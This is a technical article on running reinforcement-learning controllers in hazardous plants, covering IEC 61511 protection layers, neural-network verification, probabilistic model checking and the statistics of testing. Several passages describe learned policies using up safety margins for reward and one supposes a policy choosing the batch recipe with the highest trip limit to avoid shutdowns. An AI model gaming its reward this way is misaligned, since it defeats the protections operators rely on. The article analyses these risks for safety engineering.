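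A learned controller can increase demands on the protection system tenfold by running a vessel at slightly higher pressure. Suppose the vessel's highest pressure each day follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. If the average daily peak is 0.35 bar below the trip point, the pressure reaches the trip point about once in ten years. If the controller raises that average by 0.07 bar, to 0.28 bar below the trip point, the pressure reaches it about once a year. An operator would hardly notice the change on a screen. Real pressures rarely follow a normal distribution this closely, and the increase would be smaller if most trips came from large, sudden upsets.

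Many rewards encourage a learned controller to use up its safety margin. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (2026), trained a policy on a simplified simulation of a submarine reactor's cooling loop after its pumps have failed. Eight electric heaters simulate the reactor. The policy earns a point for each heater that is on and loses a fixed number of points if the temperature reaches the limit. It earns nothing extra for keeping a margin of ten degrees instead of one, so it can score higher by turning on more heaters and using up the margin.

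In the tests, the policy kept the temperature below the limit from a range of starting temperatures and tilt angles, and it turned heaters off when the researchers added a fault in a heat exchanger. One version had trained with temperature readings that were wrong by up to 1 kelvin. When the researchers made the errors larger, the temperature went over the limit. A protection system with its own accurate thermometer would have caught this, but the event would have counted as a demand on that system.

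### Reducing the demands

The company could add a limiter instead of buying a better cut-off. A limiter is an ordinary program that cuts back the steam before the pressure reaches the trip point. Kenexis gives the example of gas-fired industrial heaters, which heat a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the control system can turn the flame down to a minimum, which protects the tubes and avoids a full shutdown and a slow restart.

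Under IEC 61511, a company can credit a function in the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. That would be enough here to bring the learned controller's demand rate from one a year back to 0.1. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) reports that, under the second edition, the company may count only one protection layer in the control system if that system caused the demand. It therefore could not claim a factor of ten for the limiter and another for an alarm on the same system's screens.

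The limiter must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. In the guidance's example, this means a separate sensor, controller and valve. The rule-based limits around the policy at Yokkaichi are sensible engineering, but such limits would earn credit in this calculation only if they were also independent. Rules that clip the policy's output inside the same computer, using the same pressure reading, fail when that computer or reading fails.

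After installation, IEC requires the company to compare the actual number of demands with the number it assumed. The guidance says that the function may need a different SIL if demands are more frequent than assumed, and that uncontrolled changes to the control system can raise the demand rate. Because the cut-off is separate, the company doesn't have to reassess its hardware whenever it retrains the policy, but it still has to check whether the new policy will trip the cut-off more often.

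### Where independence fails

The simplest way to lose independence is to share a sensor. Suppose one pressure sensor serves both the controller and the cut-off, and once in 50 years it sticks at a normal reading. Only the relief valve then protects the vessel, so the vessel bursts from this cause alone about once in 5,000 years, which is 20 times the company's target rate. A better logic solver would not lower that rate, because it would receive the same wrong reading.

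IEC allows such a shared device only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable, which is difficult in practice even for SIL 1, according to the guidance. It is much safer for the protection system's sensor to send a copy of its reading to the control system through an isolator. A disagreement between the two systems' sensors then reveals a fault that might have gone unnoticed with only one sensor. A learned controller can use this extra reading as long as it cannot alter the sensor.

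Many modern sensors accept new settings over a network, so a command from the control system could change the range of a safety sensor. IEC requires write protection to prevent this unless a safety review allows remote changes. It also requires that operators be unable to change the protection system's software from their screens.

Batch plants need an exception to this separation, because a vessel that makes several products may need a different trip point for each, and the control system may tell the protection system which recipe is running. If a learned controller chooses the recipe, it also chooses the trip point. A policy rewarded for output could learn to select the recipe with the highest limit, whatever is actually in the vessel, because this reduces the time lost to shutdowns. The standard treats a control system that can interfere with protection in this way as safety-related,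 so the policy would have to meet the requirements that separation was meant to avoid. It would be better for the company to have a person confirm the recipe at the protection system.

Shared networks cause a similar problem when somebody attacks the plant. An intruder who takes over the learned controller can raise the pressure, and one who can also reach the logic solver can disable the trip first. The calculation for the vessel treats these events as independent, but the intruder would cause both together. Derbyshire reports that the second edition makes a security risk assessment of the protection system mandatory. For a learned controller, the assessment should cover how new weights reach the plant, especially if a vendor supplies them.

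Physically separate systems can still fail from the same cause. The guidance gives the example of two identical protection systems that each reduce risk about 3,300-fold. Together they reduce it by less than the 10 million-fold you would get by multiplying the two figures, because the same design error, careless maintenance or frozen air line can disable both. With a learned controller, the common cause may be an error in the simulator. If engineers use the same simulator to train the policy and choose the trip point, and it underestimates how fast pressure in the vessel can rise, the policy will run too close to the limit and the cut-off will act too late.

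Protection that is adequate for each vessel alone may also be inadequate when all of them need it at once. Relief valves often discharge into a common pipe, and the guidance notes that some plants do not size this pipe for every valve opening together. Conventional controllers mostly regulate one variable each, so their errors tend to occur one at a time. A single policy that sets targets for ten vessels could push all ten over their limits in the same minute. A company needs to check this case before it gives one policy control of several units, even if the original designers had good reason to dismiss it.

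### AI inside the safety function

So far the learned controller has stayed outside the protection system. A company might also want to put AI inside it, for instance a network that recognises early signs of a runaway reaction and shuts the vessel down before the pressure rises. The existing standards discourage this.

Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, summarises the treatment of AI in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard. AI is "not recommended" at SIL 2 or above, which is weaker than a ban because a developer may still argue the case to an assessor. At SIL 1 the standard is neutral. The entry predates modern deep learning and concerns AI as a way of correcting faults. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 is stricter in one case. A company that wants to qualify an ordinary industrial logic solver for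 SIL 2 on the solver's past record must show, among other things, that the solver does not use AI.

*Artificial intelligence for safety critical system* (Perez Cerrolaza et al., 2023) attributes the general reluctance to how hard such software is to explain, specify and test.

A newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (January 2024), is more open to AI but less definite. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The cut-off around the learned steam controller is an example of the second.

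The report's introduction, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), classifies AI by how far the technology can comply with existing safety standards and by how much it affects the final system. Together, these give a rough idea of the risk. The introduction also warns that a model that keeps learning may give too much weight to common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. This matters more for protection than for control, because a protective device such as a steam cut-off is needed only in rare events, and a year of live data might contain one example of such an event or none.

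TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, Ladkin (2024) still considers it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical uses.

Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain actual requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, gives a scope close to that of TR 5469 and adds AI that helps verify safety functions. Companies are to use the specification alongside existing standards, so it would not replace IEC 61508. Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

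For now, a company that needs SIL 2 or SIL 3 protection should build it from conventional parts. It can still use a network to detect trouble and shut the vessel down sooner, as long as the conventional cut-off works without the network and the company claims no credit for the network in its safety calculation. The extra shutdowns have drawbacks, however. Montana and colleagues point out that shutting down a submarine's reactor is safe for the reactor but creates new dangers for the submarine, which depends on it for power.

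### What plants have measured

The best-known example of a learned system controlling physical equipment comes from Google's data centres. In 2018 DeepMind and Google announced that one was directly controlling the cooling there and saving about 30% of the energy on average. By the companies' account, their software checked each instruction against limits the operators had set, and the local control system then checked it against its own limits. Operators could take back control at any time. The later trials with Trane, which did use reinforcement learning, are better documented and found smaller savings.

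IEC 61511 would allow two software checks little credit as layers of protection if both ran in ordinary control equipment in a plant where a failure could kill. Relying on such checks is tolerable in a data centre, because overheating mostly threatens the servers. The cooling trials are good evidence that learned control can save energy, but much weaker evidence about how such controllers affect dangerous processes.

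At the Yokkaichi chemical plant and the Fadhili gas plant, the companies kept the existing protection in place around the learned controllers. They have publicised operating results, such as days without a manual takeover and steam savings. An engineer responsible for the protection would also want to know how often each plant tripped before and after the change.

A company would need 30 years without a demand to show with 95% confidence that a controller causes no more than 0.1 demands a year. If the policy at Yokkaichi had gone four years without tripping the protection, that would rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year.

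Companies can record near misses as well as trips, so they don't have to wait 30 years. If daily peak pressure came within 0.2 bar of the trip point about 25 times a year under the old controller and does so about 75 times a year under the new one, the company will have evidence of a change within months. It can't calculate the new trip rate directly from those counts, because the worst upsets may have causes that never occur on ordinary days. Until it has better evidence, it should size the protection for the higher rate, and it can relax the requirement later if trips turn out to be less frequent.

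## Proving properties of a trained policy

Counting trips and near misses shows how a controller has behaved so far. A proof can also cover situations that have never occurred, because it applies to every state in a specified region. Such proofs are now routine for small neural networks analyzed alone. They are much harder when the analysis includes the plant, and the controllers researchers have verified this way are tiny.

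### One network, one property

To verify a network, an engineer specifies a region of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y. A program called a solver then tries to prove that the network's output N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the pump controller, X might be every tank level from 30% to 40%, at any hour and any electricity price, and Y might be all pump speeds of at least 90% of the maximum.

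The solver searches for an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it finds one, such as a level of 34% at six in the evening when power is expensive, the engineers can replay this counterexample in the simulator. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in X. The solver may also run out of time before it establishes either result.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show why this is difficult. Let x be the tank's distance from its target level, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and let y be the size of the correction to the pump speed:

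$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates a lower and upper limit for each unit. Since x runs from −1 to 1, both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property, even though y never exceeds 1. The tank cannot be above and below its target at once, so one hidden unit is always zero, but interval bounds treat the two units as independent.

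Splitting the problem into cases restores the lost information. If x is positive, h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. The same argument works for negative x. But each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to write each bound as a function of x. Between −1 and 1, a ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, so h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the solver adds these, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The best current tools use such linear bounds and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

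### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for these tools is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice originally came from a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

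*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that handles ReLUs directly and splits a unit only after several attempts to avoid doing so. It often needed to split only about 10% of the units. The solver took at most 93 seconds on each of eight simple preliminary problems, while two leading general-purpose solvers solved none of them within four hours.

The researchers then checked ten safety properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45, for a total of 171 combinations of property and network. The property held in 130 of these and failed in 36, and the solver ran out of time on five. Two of the properties forbid "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. One property took 50 hours to prove on one network.

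All but one of the 36 failures involved the same property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. According to *Reluplex*, this behaviour is acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. That may be right, but accepting it means dropping a requirement after the networks failed it. In a safety case, someone independent of the developers should have to approve such a change.

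### Network verification since then

Verification has become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools in the field's annual competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. Engineers can now also follow a worked example for a commercial toolbox, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. The table gives the winning tool's results; "solved" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample.

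| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid dispatch | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 63 of 69 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

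The difficulty of proving a property depends on the range of inputs it covers as well as the size of the network. The winning tool handled an image classifier with 138 million weights because each problem concerned small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. A pump controller has far fewer weights, but its owner wants a proof that covers every tank level at every hour.

The power-grid networks predict how much each generator should produce. The solver checks whether the predictions balance supply and demand and keep lines, generators and voltages within their limits, to a set tolerance. It checks only loads close to one known to have a workable solution, so even a full set of proofs would leave most of the grid's possible conditions unexamined.

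The tools can also give wrong results. One set of 50 problems, which the winning tool's developers had proposed, contained only false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. The tool that came second overall wrongly reported 12 of them as proved, and another reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. A company that relies on a proof should therefore confirm it with a second tool and verify the network as installed, especially if it has converted the weights to 8-bit numbers.

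### Adding the plant

A proof that the pump runs fast when the tank is low does not show that the tank stays above 30%. That depends on how the water level responds and on what the controller does next. *Reachability analysis* follows the controller and the plant together. It starts from a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, then repeats:

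$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, \pi(x), w) : x \in R_k,\ w \in W \,\}$$

The system starts in a state from the set X₀. At each step, the policy π chooses an action based on the current state x, and the plant model f computes the next state from x, the action and a disturbance w, such as demand, from an allowed set W. The set R_k contains all states reachable at step k. If no R_k up to step T overlaps the set of unsafe states U, the system is safe at each of those steps. If the plant's state changes continuously, the analysis must also cover the states between steps.

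The symbol ⊇ allows R_{k+1} to be larger than the exact set, which is usually impractical to calculate. Suppose a fire starts with the town's tank between 40% and 45% full, and the policy runs the pump at full speed throughout. The tank loses 1.25 percentage points every 15 minutes, so after two hours it is between 30% and 35% full. But if the solver can establish only that the pump runs at 90% to 100% of full speed, delivering 135 to 150 cubic metres an hour, it must allow for a loss of up to 1.625 points per step. After eight steps, the calculated range is 27% to 35%. The proof fails even though the policy is safe, because a small error in bounding the network's output accumulates over the eight steps.

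Real tools have the same problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition that tested four tools on 12 control problems. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs. One tool verified a drone's climb to a target height in 33 seconds, another took 58 minutes, and a third verified it only for a much smaller set of starting positions. In another problem, a controller trained by reinforcement learning has to keep a spacecraft within a speed limit for 40 seconds as it approaches another craft, and no tool verified it. Simulated runs looked stable, but one tool's computed set of reachable states kept growing until it was useless.

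Developers can train a policy in ways that make it easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues report that, for a small robot that must avoid an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states. A company that intends to rely on proofs should therefore choose its verification method before it trains the policy.

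### Certificates for all time

Reachability usually covers a fixed period, but a water tank has to stay safe indefinitely. A *barrier certificate* can show this without following the system step by step. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&B(x) \le 0 && \text{for every starting state } x \in X_0\\
&B(x) > 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } x \in U\\
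&B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(x,\pi(x),w)) \le 0 && \text{for every disturbance } w \in W
\end{aligned}
$$

The function B of the system's state is zero or less at the start and stays zero or less after every step. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system can never reach one.

Suppose the morning peak lasts three hours and draws 170 cubic metres an hour, while the pump delivers at most 150. The 1,000-cubic-metre tank loses at least 2 percentage points an hour. To keep it above the 40% limit during the peak, the engineers could try

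$$B(\ell, h) = 40 + 2h - \ell$$

where ℓ is the level in percent and h is the number of hours of peak demand still to come. With the pump at full speed, ℓ and 2h fall at the same rate, so B does not rise. At the start of the peak h is 3, so the tank must be at least 46% full. A level of 43% looks safe on the operator's screen, but no pump setting can then keep the tank above 40% until the peak ends. A certificate for every hour of the day would need further terms that make the policy refill the tank overnight.

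A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a system settles at a target state x*. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it has to fall at every step:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad V(f(x,\pi(x))) < V(x) \quad \text{for } x \ne x^*$$

If these conditions hold wherever V is below some value c, a system that starts in that region stays there and, for the continuous functions engineers normally use, approaches the target. This guarantee suits a cooling system that should return to a set temperature better than it suits the water tank, which is supposed to fill and empty every day.

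Finding B or V is the hard part. Researchers often train a second neural network as the certificate and then use a solver to check the conditions. The last two rows of the competition table are problems of this kind. They involve at most six state variables, and their conditions must hold across a whole region of states, not just near one example as in most network problems. Engineers can also use a barrier function as a filter that corrects unsafe commands while the controller runs.

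### Probabilities for a blood bank

Some requirements cannot hold with certainty. No blood bank can guarantee that it will never run out, because demand on a bad day may exceed anything it could have stored. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates how likely this is. It needs a finite list of states and the probability of every move between them. Once the policy has fixed the action in each state, a program can calculate the probability p_k(s) of reaching a bad state within k steps of state s:

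$$
p_k(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in E \\ 0 & \text{if } s \notin E \text{ and } k = 0 \\ \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, p_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

E is the set of bad states, and P(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. The answer has no sampling error, so the method can find events that would almost never appear in a simulation.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this to a learned policy for ordering platelets, a blood product that expires within five days. The model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands that needs about 144 pools of platelets a week, and it counts four pools as one unit. A state consists of the day of the week, the number of units of each age, the units on order, and whether the next event is an order or the day's demand. The policy can order up to 30 units on a weekday and none at weekends, and orders arrive the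 next morning. Demand is random, averaging 8 units on Wednesdays and 1.75 on Saturdays, and the bank issues its oldest stock first. Training penalised each missing unit five times as heavily as each expired one.

The policy is a network with three layers of 256 neurons. Under this policy, the system can reach only about 5,200 of the model's 1.68 million states, which keeps the calculation small. Within 200 steps, or about 100 days, the bank has a 2.9% chance of running out completely and a 1.05% chance of filling its storage, which Gross uses as a sign of potential waste. If the risk stays constant, the chance of running out within a year is about one in ten.

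In about half of the cases where the bank runs out, stock never drops below five units beforehand, so a manager watching for low stock would get no warning. Gross also repeated the calculation with altered versions of the policy. Hiding the number of freshest units from the network made running out more than 11 times as likely, while replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6 made almost no difference.

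The learned policy is far from the best available. On the same model, the model checker found that the lowest achievable probability of running out is about 3 in 10 billion. That optimum presumably ignores waste, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but a gap this large suggests training left a lot of avoidable risk. A blood bank would need a good reason to use reinforcement learning on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Gross notes that exact solutions become impractical in more detailed models, where checking a single policy can still be feasible.

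The 2.9% figure also leaves out many of the shortages that would harm patients, because the model adds the next delivery in the same step as it meets the day's demand. If patients need 12 units when the bank holds 10 and has 8 on order, they are two units short, but the bank starts the next day with 8 and so does not count as having "run out". A better property would count every day on which demand exceeded stock.

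### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, developers usually retrain the policy, which can cause new failures elsewhere. Forbidding the last action before the failure often doesn't help because the mistake was made earlier. For example, if the tank is 43% full when the morning peak begins, the mistake happened during the night.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a failed safety proof to guide repairs to the controller. Their controllers divide the possible states into small cells and take one fixed action in each, much like a pump controller with a few coarse inputs. The method runs reachability analysis forwards until it finds an unsafe state, then looks for a different action that avoids it. If there is none, it goes back a step and tries again. Repairs for different failures may require different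 actions in the same cell, so a separate solver looks for one set of changes that satisfies them all. The method then changes only the cells in that set and repeats the analysis from the earliest step affected.

In a cruise-control task, the method repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never hit the car in front. When the researchers supplied the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, repair and verification took about two seconds and changed 8% of the cells. Without that set, the process took 19 seconds and changed 13%. The repaired controllers also earned a higher average reward than the originals. An alternative method that retrained the controllers for another 200,000 steps never reached a perfect safety record, even in simulation.

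The original controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. The method fixed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the violation might have been a rare event that the tests missed or a false alarm from loose bounds.

Small patches would also simplify a safety case, because the controller gives the same output as before in every unpatched cell. The company would still need to recheck how the system behaves over time, since one changed action can lead to states the old policy never visited. So far the method has worked only on systems with a few state variables, and on controllers built as logic circuits rather than conventional neural networks.

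### What the proof assumes

A proof holds only for the plant model and the properties someone specified. The platelet study shows how a specified property can fail to capture the harm. The cruise-control proof covers all future time but assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. The corresponding problem in the 2026 competition lets that car brake suddenly but covers only five seconds.

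Assumptions about timing can also reverse the result. In another competition problem, a controller has to bring a pendulum into a target range within half a second. Three tools assumed that the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and verified that it meets this requirement. A fourth assumed that it updates continuously and found a violation.

Simulation also depends on a model, and it samples only some of the cases within that model. A proof makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can widen them. If the proof for the town's tank has to cover a worn pump as well as a new one, it fails at the 40% limit, and the company learns before the pump wears out that it will need the 46% limit. However, the company must keep the tank fuller as the assumptions widen, and some policies that are safe in practice will fail the proof. Widening the assumptions also can't account for an effect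 that is missing from the model.

Missing properties are harder to deal with. Hazard analysis is the best available way to find them, although it can miss some too. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a proof about a network gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. For the pump controller, a proof of a minimum pump speed belongs in the safety case only alongside a calculation showing that this speed keeps enough water in the tank.

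### Whether AI can lower the cost

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs, and a small, trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. There is much less evidence that AI can do the same for control software. Kresse and colleagues used generative AI to help formulate their mathematical claims, write the proofs, produce code and derive the first version of the formulas that bound how far each system can move between controller updates. They reviewed all of this work, and at least one of them independently verified the technical information. Their statement on AI use gives no estimate of the time saved, so it is unclear how much time AI saved them after accounting for the checking.

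The formulas that bound movement between updates need especially careful checking. The safety guarantee for a repaired controller assumes that these formulas cover every possible movement, so if one bound is slightly too small, the certificate may be false even though the rest of the argument is correct. The formulas are also short and precise, which makes them good candidates for a computer-checked proof.

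AI could also propose barrier functions, because a bad guess does no harm if a reliable program checks the conditions. The competition results show that network solvers are not yet reliable enough for their answers to be accepted unchecked. Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that large AI models could also draft specifications and point out missing assumptions, provided that people or programs check the results independently. A program can check that a specification is consistent, but not that a tank at 30% holds enough water for the fire brigade. AI is therefore likely to make the proof easier to produce, but the water company will still have to measure its pumps, record its demand and agree on the limits with the people who depend on them.

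## Testing in simulation and in the field

A proof applies only to a model of the plant, so a company still has to run the policy and count failures. This works well for failures that happen every week, but not for those that might happen once a century. A year without an accident rules out only accident rates above about three a year. Simulators can provide far more operating hours, but the results are reliable only if the simulator represents the plant accurately.

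### The rule of three

Suppose a policy has the same unknown chance p of failing in every hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n hours is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n per hour, n hours without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The 2,000 hours without a breach in the Chinese data centre therefore ruled out only rates above about one in 670 hours. To support a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours, testers need 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. Testing to the airliner limit of one failure in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the 34-year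 test would have to last 54 years.

The rule assumes that hours are independent and that conditions and the policy do not change. All of these assumptions are doubtful for a learned controller. For example, the 168 hours of data from a hot week are not independent, because they all come from one heatwave. Simulated tests can avoid this problem by counting each whole day or week as a single trial.

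Conditions also have to occur as often in the test as in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes building a probability model of the operating domain and drawing random test cases from it. That works for demand and weather, but less well for tank levels, because the policy determines how often the tank is low.

Retraining restarts the count of operating hours. A water company that retrains its controller every spring never collects more than 8,760 hours on any one policy, so its field record can never rule out a rate of three failures a year.

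Testing several policies and choosing one that passes also weakens the evidence. Suppose a company trains 20 policies that all fail slightly too often, and gives each one a test that a bad policy has a 5% chance of passing. There is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) requires test scenarios that are independent of the controller, and says that testers who validate several candidates must divide the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure rises from about 3/n (the rule of three) to about 6/n.

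### The argument that testing cannot be enough

Two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for one failure.

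Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure rates of an experimental program after each of its first six fixes. They estimated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

They also rejected writing several versions and letting them vote, because the benefit depends on the versions failing independently. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same objection applies to training three policies from different random seeds and letting them vote on the pump speed, since all three learn from the same simulator and reward.

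Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a clean test. For an assessor who starts with no opinion, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

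Evidence about the development method adds limited assurance. If a method has produced ten good systems out of ten, a similar calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will also be good, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be.

In one reply to this argument, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) contends that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. He accepts that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

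Butler and Finelli noted an exception to their argument for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach even the one-in-a-billion target in 16 months. Butler and Finelli thought few real-time control systems would qualify, but the pump controller comes close because it makes only 96 decisions a day. If one processor can simulate a day in a tenth of a second, it can simulate 300,000 hours in about 20 minutes and three billion hours in under five months.

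For this kind of controller, the shortage of test hours is no longer the main problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made the same point about software in general. They stood by their basic message but denied having set a numerical limit for all systems. They wrote that fast computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides whether each result is correct. With a learned controller, the biggest doubt is usually about the accuracy of the simulated plant.

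Another approach is to make better use of what assessors know before testing. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. About 20,500 tests without a failure would raise confidence in the weaker claim to 95%, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three.

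The saving is modest, and it depends on the tests being independent. Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who suspects they aren't, perhaps because every test is unusually easy or because some failures go undetected. That assessor's confidence rises at first and then falls as tests without failures accumulate, because a very long run of them begins to suggest that the tests can't reveal failures. The exception is a system so simple that it may contain no faults, which is hard to believe of a neural network. A reviewer who reads a report of ten million simulated days without a failure should therefore ask whether the simulator can produce failures.

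### Importance sampling

Most simulated evenings are uneventful and tell testers very little. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If testers draw scenarios x₁ to xₙ from an altered distribution q instead of the real one p, they estimate the failure probability as

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

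The bracket is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The fraction is a weight that makes each failure count for less if the test made it artificially common.

The thrifty policy from the hazard analysis let the tank run too low on one evening in 2,000, when a large fire broke out. Ordinary simulation needs about 200,000 evenings to estimate that rate with a relative standard error of 10%. Testers can instead simulate a fire on half of the evenings. Fires are then 1,000 times as common as in reality, so the testers give each failure a weight of 0.001. In 1,000 evenings the tank runs too low about 500 times, and the estimated rate is 500 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 2,000. With this method, about 100 evenings are enough for the same precision.

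Testers need some idea of where the failures are to use this method. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the altered distribution must cover every scenario that can fail. If the testers never include a stuck valve, the estimate leaves out every failure that a stuck valve would cause, and nothing in the result shows the omission. Keeping a share of ordinary evenings in the mix is therefore safer, and it also stops any single weight from becoming huge.

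Testing risky scenarios more often can reveal failures in fewer runs, but the results must then be weighted to correct for the uneven sampling, and large weights can remove much of the benefit. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict which scenarios were risky for a robot. The approach suits simulation, where their walking robot failed in only 3.58 runs per 10,000, so uniform sampling would find one failure in about 2,800 runs. When they tested a real robot arm picking up a banana, however, their 50 weighted trials gave only as much information as about 12 ordinary ones.

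When testers alter the probabilities at every step of a run, the weights for the steps multiply together. If they make each of a day's 96 demand readings 10% more likely than in reality, the day as a whole becomes about 9,400 times as likely. It is better to alter the probabilities of only a few events, such as a fire or a stuck sensor.

### Adaptive stress testing

Testers who don't know where the failures are can train a second policy to find them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances in a simulation, with this reward:

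$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

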